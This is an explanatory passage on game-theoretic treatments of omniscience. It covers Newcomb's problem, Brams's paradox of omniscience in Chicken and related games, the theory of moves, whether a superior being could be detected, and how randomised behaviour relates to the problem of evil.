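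*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) recommends taking both boxes if the game is played once and one box if it continues indefinitely. In a continuing game, cooperating now can also affect how the other player behaves later, a benefit that two-boxers can recognise. Nozick's description leaves it unclear which game the person is playing, so both answers can seem right.

### Which game is it?

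The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford also think that the two sides are solving different problems. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, describe two games, one for each answer:

- In the one-boxer's game, the being controls how its prediction depends on the person's choice. The person chooses, and the prediction matches with whatever accuracy the being has achieved. With a perfect predictor, one box brings $1 million and two bring $1,000.
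- In the two-boxer's game, the being controls only the probability of each prediction. The person chooses independently of it, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

Each answer is correct for its own game, but the two games are incompatible. If the person can choose independently of the prediction and decides by tossing a fair coin, the being will be right half the time, however good its method. A being guaranteed to be 90% accurate therefore cannot coexist with a person who is free in this sense. Improving the being's accuracy doesn't settle which game they are playing. Wolpert and Benford show that the paradox comes from an incomplete description of the game, but someone facing the boxes would still need to know which description was true. Newcomb, who had worked with Benford, said he would take one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

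Brams defines omniscience as if the person moved first and SB replied, which favours the one-boxer's game. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's readers, also argued that Newcomb's problem was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. Nozick answered that anyone who says this has to explain why the original problem seems so much less clear than the open game.

In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (2016), the economist Thomas Weber focuses on the order of moves. The being fills the box and the person chooses, but the person thinks there is some chance that the being will then see the choice and change the contents. If that happens, taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings only $1,000. If it doesn't, taking both brings an extra $1,000. One box is the better choice if the person thinks the chance that the being will respond is at least $1,000 / $1,000,000,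 or one in a thousand.

This figure measures confidence about who moves last, so it can't be compared with the 0.5005 threshold, which concerns the accuracy of a prediction. In Weber's solution, the being knows how confident the person is, works out what they will do and always predicts correctly. Weber criticises Brams's 1975 analysis for treating accuracy as a fixed number when it should follow from the players' choices. He says Rapoport (1975) had begun to raise this problem in *Comment on Brams's Discussion of Newcomb's Paradox*, published in the same journal issue as Brams's article.

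A two-boxer can accept Weber's answer, since the person's choice does affect the contents of the box if the being moves last. But it resolves the puzzle by relaxing one of its rules. A person who was certain that the being could not touch the box again would have zero confidence that it would respond later, and would take both boxes.

His approach works better for the revelation game, where the person can wait to see whether SB appears and doesn't need to predict it. With ranks as payoffs, SB gains one point by appearing if the person waits and loses one point if the person has already decided, so SB should appear if it thinks the chance of waiting is above 1/2. If SB values being believed ten times as much as hiding, a chance above 1/10 is enough.

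## Games in which omniscience hurts, and games in which it cannot be detected

A good predictor brings about cooperation in the eight games Brams and Kilgour picked out, but loses in Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each driver's best outcome is to keep going while the other swerves (4), followed by both swerving (3), swerving alone (2) and a collision (1).

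| | The person swerves | The person keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **SB swerves** | (3,3) | (2,4) |
| **SB keeps going** | (4,2) | (1,1) |

Neither driver has a dominant strategy, because each does best to keep going if the other swerves and to swerve if the other keeps going. The game has two Nash equilibria, (2,4) and (4,2), and nothing in the matrix favours one over the other.

Now suppose that SB is omniscient and the person knows it. If the person swerves, SB foresees this and keeps going, which gives the person a 2. If the person keeps going, SB foresees that too and swerves to get a 2 rather than a 1, which gives the person a 4. The person therefore keeps going, and the outcome is (2,4). Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

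The person can exploit SB's omniscience only if SB acts on its prediction. The person also has to know that SB can predict their choice, since someone who didn't know might swerve out of caution and give SB its best outcome. Finally, the person has to be able to go through with the choice. SB foresees what the person will actually do, so vowing not to swerve doesn't help a driver who would lose their nerve at the last moment.

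Brams says SB does worse than the person because it gets a 2 and the person gets a 4. Some theorists distrust comparing one player's ranks with another's, but the harm to SB doesn't depend on that comparison. The game has two equilibria, and SB ends up at the one it likes less.

A fallible SB can be in the same position. If SB predicts correctly with probability p, and ranks serve as payoffs, the person's expected payoff is 1 + 3p from keeping going and 3 − p from swerving. Keeping going is better when p is above 1/2. But ranks badly understate how much worse a collision is than the other outcomes. If a collision is worth −100 to the person instead of 1, keeping going is better only if SB is right more than about 98% of the time.

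The same reasoning appears in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online forum discussion. It starts from a game in which a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player collects their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows the agent can simulate them writes 9, and the agent's best reply is 1. One commenter compared this to Chicken and recalled that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses". The commenter concluded that a God would refuse to play, or would change the game or its payoffs.

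Others in the discussion disagreed about where the human's advantage comes from. Some thought that being predictable amounts to a binding commitment. One pointed out that a rock on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another observed that the result would be the same if one player showed their move and left the room. The simplest explanation is that Chicken rewards whoever commits first, and SB's foresight makes it move second.

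The paradox would also disappear if SB preferred colliding to giving way alone. Its dominant strategy would then be to keep going, so the person would have to swerve and SB would get a 4.

### How many games have the paradox

Brams finds the paradox in six of the 78 two-by-two ordinal games, including Chicken. All six have two equilibria, and the players prefer different ones. SB's foresight in effect lets the person choose between them. None of the six is among the eight games in which prediction leads to cooperation, because those have at most one equilibrium.

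SB doesn't always lose much. For example, a couple may want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. If one is omniscient and the other knows it, the other can set off for their favourite place. The omniscient partner will follow and get their second-best evening.

In two more games, the person ends with a higher rank than SB but doesn't get their own best outcome. The result is (2,3), with SB's rank first, though Brams's note prints the ranks reversed. Both players would prefer (3,4), but they can't reach it because SB would foresee the person aiming for it and switch to the reply that gives SB a 4, leaving the person with a 2 at most.

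Brams, crediting a remark by Vladimir Lefebvre, suggests that SB loses because it knows the future. But this foresight hurts SB only because the person knows about it. If SB could keep its foresight secret, it could pick its best reply without this disadvantage. An SB that expects to play Chicken therefore has a reason to hide its omniscience, apart from any wish to test people's faith.

### Letting the players move again

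Brams avoids this problem by letting play continue after the players make their first choices at the same time. They can then take turns switching strategies, as in the later version of the revelation game. This makes (3,3) stable in Chicken.

Suppose both drivers have swerved and SB considers keeping going instead, which would move play to (4,2). The person would then keep going too, moving play to (1,1). SB would have to swerve to escape its worst outcome, and play would stop at (2,4), the person's best. SB can foresee that it would end up with 2 instead of 3, so it stays at (3,3). The person has the same reason to stay.

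Brams and Ismail (2018), in *Stabilizing Cooperative Outcomes in Two-Person Games*, use a later version of the rules and find that (3,3) is stable if play begins there. From the other three outcomes, the result depends on who moves first. At (2,4), where the paradox leaves the players, SB would like to move first, because if it stopped swerving, the person would swerve to avoid the collision and play would end at (4,2). The person can prevent this by swerving before SB moves, which leads to (3,3). At (1,1), each player wants the other to swerve first.

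In the other five games, Brams finds two possible final outcomes. A player who has missed out on their favourite outcome can reach it by passing through one that is bad for both players. SB's foresight no longer hurts it, but the theory doesn't determine which player will prevail.

Real drivers cannot back out of a collision. The moves make more sense in a trade war or a strike, where both sides can suffer for a while and then relent. Even there, as in the revelation game, the analysis works only if the players lose nothing by passing through (1,1).

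### When moves may not help

Brams also describes a second paradox of omniscience that further moves may not resolve. It affects six games, including one he calls the Testing Game. In this game, SB decides whether to test the person, and the person decides whether to prepare. In her review of the book, Vierling-Claassen explains that if we ignore SB's omniscience, the game leads to a suboptimal outcome in which the person prepares and SB doesn't test them.

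Brams applies the game both to God's command that Abraham sacrifice Isaac and to temptation as a divine test. Vierling-Claassen thinks these are very different kinds of test and would like each analysed separately. The difference affects what "preparing" can mean, since a person can spend years building resistance to temptation, but Abraham had no warning that God would ask for his son. The two cases may therefore need different preference rankings, and a result for one may not carry over to the other.

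Foresight can also leave both players worse off, as the missile crisis game shows. When Brams and Kilgour let the United States predict the Soviet choice, the outcome was (3,3), a blockade followed by withdrawal. Now suppose the Soviets can predict the American choice instead, and the Americans know it. The Soviets will keep their missiles if the Americans blockade, which gives the Americans a 1, and withdraw if the Americans strike, which gives them a 2. The Americans therefore strike, and the outcome is (2,2), which is worse for both sides than (3,3).

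Alternating moves would fix this in theory. The Americans would switch from the air strike to a blockade, and the Soviets would not bring the missiles back, because the Americans would then return to the strike. But the first switch is impossible in practice, because an air strike cannot be undone.

### Is the paradox resolved?

The philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games". A game in normal form is set out as a table of strategies, like the matrices above, and each player chooses once. Jordan seems right about these games. The theory of moves doesn't help an SB that has one chance to swerve, because the moves that would save it belong to a different game. Brams nearly concedes this when he writes that "new rules of the game may save him".

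The remaining dispute is over which game better represents dealings between God and people. Brams's rules better fit the long relationships with many reversals that the Hebrew Bible describes, while Jordan's better fit a single irrevocable choice, such as whether to eat the forbidden fruit.

Jordan doesn't think omniscience is always a handicap. He discusses a "paradox of altruism", in which players who each try to do the best for the others make everyone worse off. In O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, for example, a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. An omniscient husband would have known that she would sell her hair, and would have kept his watch.

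Jordan also argues that divine attributes other than omniscience can be strategic liabilities, and he discusses a paradox of moral perfection. Goodness could be a handicap in Chicken, because a person who knows that SB would never risk killing anyone can keep going and rely on SB to swerve. SB could lose this way without predicting anything.

### Could the person tell?

In the subtitle of *Superior Beings*, Brams asks how we would know if such beings existed. He calls a game decidable if the person can work out whether the opponent is superior. He compares the problem to one in artificial intelligence, where researchers have long struggled to say how to distinguish human from artificial intelligence.

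The word "undecidable" comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a procedure can list its axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some statements. Brams uses the word more loosely, about what a player can infer from an opponent's behaviour. In a note, Brams points to a result closer to Gödel's, J. P. Jones's proof that in some fairly simple win-or-lose games one player has a winning strategy but it is impossible to decide which.

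Brams counts the undecidable games among the 57 two-by-two games with no outcome that is best for both players. He considers moving power, staying power and the power to make credible threats. A power is effective if the outcome depends on which player has it. Moving power is effective in the revelation game, for example, because the outcome is (4,2) if SB has it and (3,4) if the person does.

At least one kind of power is effective in 26 of the 57 games. In the other 31, none is. These divide into two groups:

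- In 24 games, which Brams calls undecidable or semi-undecidable, the players rank the outcome differently, but it is the same whichever of them has the power.
- In seven games, which he calls fair, the outcome is (3,3), so neither player comes out ahead.

A superior being (SB) that gains nothing from its power looks like an ordinary player because it gets only what an ordinary player would have got in its place. If SB does worse than the person, its superiority is even less apparent. Brams's narrower count of undecidable games leaves out the fair ones. If undecidability simply means that SB's power makes no difference, all 31 games qualify, and powerlessness is "more the rule than the exception". This broader definition also avoids comparing the two players' ranks.

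The figure of 31 out of 57 gives every matrix equal weight. It is not a probability, because a person's dealings with God are not drawn at random from a list of games. If SB and the person mostly met in situations like the revelation game, SB's power would usually matter, however many other games were undecidable.

The person could not necessarily detect SB in the other 26 games either, so 26 is a generous estimate of the number in which SB is detectable. An ordinary opponent might reach the same outcome through luck, stubbornness or a successful bluff. The person would also have to know SB's preferences to recognise the outcome as a triumph for SB.

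But it leaves out the ability to predict random choices, which would be the easiest power to test. Suppose the person repeatedly plays a game in which SB has no dominant strategy, and secretly tosses a coin to make each choice. An omniscient SB would always choose the best reply, while an ordinary opponent would have less than one chance in a million of doing so 20 times in a row. The person could therefore find strong evidence of omniscience even if each single outcome looked ordinary. To stay hidden, SB would sometimes have to choose the wrong reply.

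### Arbitrary behaviour and the problem of evil

Even an SB that doesn't want to hide may have a reason to act arbitrarily, which Brams thinks makes it even harder to tell whether it is superior. An invented example shows how acting arbitrarily can benefit SB when its powers of detection are good but fallible.

The person either lies or tells the truth, and SB decides whether to believe them. SB loses 3 points if it believes a lie and 1 point if it disbelieves the truth, and the person gains whatever SB loses. SB can tell a lie from the truth 80% of the time.

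If SB always trusts its detection, the person does best by always lying. SB then believes 20% of the lies and loses 0.6 points on average. SB's best policy is to disbelieve two out of every seven statements that it detects as true, chosen at random. It then believes only one lie in seven, and its average loss when the person lies falls to about 0.43 points. Its average loss from disbelieving the truth when the person is honest is the same, so the person can no longer gain by choosing between lying and honesty.

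An honest person would find SB's behavior baffling, because SB disbelieves them about 43% of the time, compared with 20% if it trusted its detection. Even when SB has detected that they are honest, it may treat them as a liar because of a random choice. SB can't exempt honest people without also helping liars.

In Brams's view of the problem of evil, a policy like this one could cause people to suffer regardless of what they deserve. Brams adds that an SB acting this way need not be remorseless or vindictive. If people judge it amoral, they do so because its choices appear haphazard. Vierling-Claassen describes a related pressure towards arbitrariness in the book, from the conflict between God's desire to remain unknowable and the human desire to understand him.

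This answers only part of the problem. It explains how undeserved suffering could be rational for SB, but a benevolent SB would also have to consider the harm to the innocent. In the example, SB and the person have completely opposed interests, which is not how believers usually think of a loving God. Randomness also doesn't explain suffering that God inflicts on purpose, such as the trials of Abraham and Job, which Penguin cites in its description of Brams's *Divine Games* as cases where God's conduct looks "morally dubious".

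The explanation also depends on SB's fallibility. As SB's detection improves, it should disbelieve a smaller share of the statements that appear true. In this example, that share reaches zero when detection is perfect, because SB then has no reason to treat an honest person as a liar.
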